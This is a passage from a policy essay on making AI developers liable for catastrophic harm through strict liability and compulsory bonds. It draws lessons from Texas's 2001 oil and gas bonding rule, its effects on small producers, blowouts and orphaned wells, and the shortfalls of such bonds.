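American proposals disagree about whether developers should be liable for AI disasters. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, would hold the largest developers strictly liable for all catastrophic harm their models cause. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model acted on its own. But strict liability alone would not solve the judgment-proof problem, because a developer with $500 million could still lose only that much.

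Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill described here as introduced in February, a developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report would not be liable for critical harms unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026). For a developer that met these conditions, a voluntary stake could be one of the few sums it would lose if its safeguards failed.

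AI Frontiers suggests that regulators could make catastrophe bonds a condition of licensing AI developers, as they require financial cover for nuclear plants and offshore drilling. It projects that the bonds would raise $350 million to $500 million at first, which would pay for 5% or less of a $10 billion disaster. It suggests the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

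In August, Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed four enacted measures on AI developers, from Illinois, New York and Virginia. Their titles refer to safety, transparency, education and independent verification. None of the titles mentions bonds or insurance, although the measures could still require either.

### What happened when Texas required bonds

Oil and gas regulation provides some of the best evidence on compulsory stakes. When a well stops producing, its owner is supposed to seal it to keep it from polluting groundwater. Some owners go bankrupt first and leave the state to pay. In 2001 and 2002, Texas collected only a third of the $5.2 million in penalties it imposed for oil and gas violations, mainly because companies had gone out of business.

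Texas had required bonds from some producers since 1991, but most avoided them by paying a $100 annual fee for firms with good records. A 2001 law ended that option. Boomhower (2015), in *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets*, describes the new terms. A producer had to post $2 for each foot of well depth, or a fixed sum based on its number of wells:

| Number of wells | Fixed bond |
|---|---|
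| Up to 10 | $25,000 |
| 11 to 99 | $50,000 |
| 100 or more | $250,000 |

Almost all producers that posted bonds bought them from an insurer, which promised to pay the state if the producer left a mess behind. The insurer typically charged 1% to 2.5% of the bond each year, but could charge a risky firm more than 10% to 15% and demand collateral. On a $25,000 bond, a safe producer might pay $500 a year and a risky one $3,750. (Boomhower's own example gives $330 and $2,475 for a firm with five wells, but it leaves out the rate of $2 a foot.)

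Each producer had to comply when it renewed its annual licence, and renewal dates were spread through the year. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used this timing to separate the effect of the bonds from changes in oil prices and other conditions. *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* shows that the rule pushed out about 5% to 7% of producers. Among the smallest fifth, the share leaving rose from 16.5% in the year before the rule to 28.3% in the year it took effect. Among the largest fifth, it stayed at about 7%.

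Environmental results improved too. Firms leaving the industry abandoned 65% fewer wells for each site they had operated. Violations of water protection rules fell by about 24%. Blowouts, in which a driller loses control of a well's pressure, fell by 69%, or by 51% when Boomhower used neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison. Some of the improvement came about because the small firms with the worst environmental records left and production shifted to larger firms that followed the rules, as the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains.

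The bonds that Texas oil and gas producers had to post were much smaller than the worst possible harm, since a blowout can cost tens of millions of dollars. They could still change behaviour because insurers charged risky firms more, and some of those firms could not afford to stay in business. A compulsory AI bond might work similarly even if it covered only a fraction of a disaster. But insurers in Texas could look at a producer's finances and safety record, and could easily verify whether a well had been left unsealed, whereas insurers know much less about which AI safeguards will fail.

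The Texas bonds did not raise enough money to clean up the wells that firms still abandoned. In 2015, they covered only a sixth of the state's clean-up costs, according to the Pulitzer Center (2021). Other states have had the same problem. In *Managing Environmental Liability*, Ho found that in 11 of 13 states, bonds were too small to cover the average cost of sealing an abandoned well. A $25,000 bond on ten wells provides $2,500 for each, whereas NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) puts the usual cost at $20,000 to $180,000. By April 2026, Texas had more than 12,000 abandoned wells, 37% more than a year earlier, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow* (2026).

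Utah has tried to match the bond more closely to the risk. Companies there must now post more if they have many wells they might abandon, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *States are taking action to stop future orphaned wells* (2026). An AI regulator could similarly require larger bonds for models that are cheaper to break or could do more damage.

Companies can also avoid cleanup costs by selling old wells to smaller firms that may never pay them. In a study summarised by NBER, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman examined hundreds of thousands of wells in four states. Five years after a sale, wells that no longer produced were 5 percentage points less likely to have been sealed than similar wells that had not changed hands. Some buyers had lower costs and could keep wells running for longer, but other sales may have let the seller avoid paying for cleanup. An AI developer could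 likewise release a risky model through a small company with few assets, unless the law also held the developer liable.
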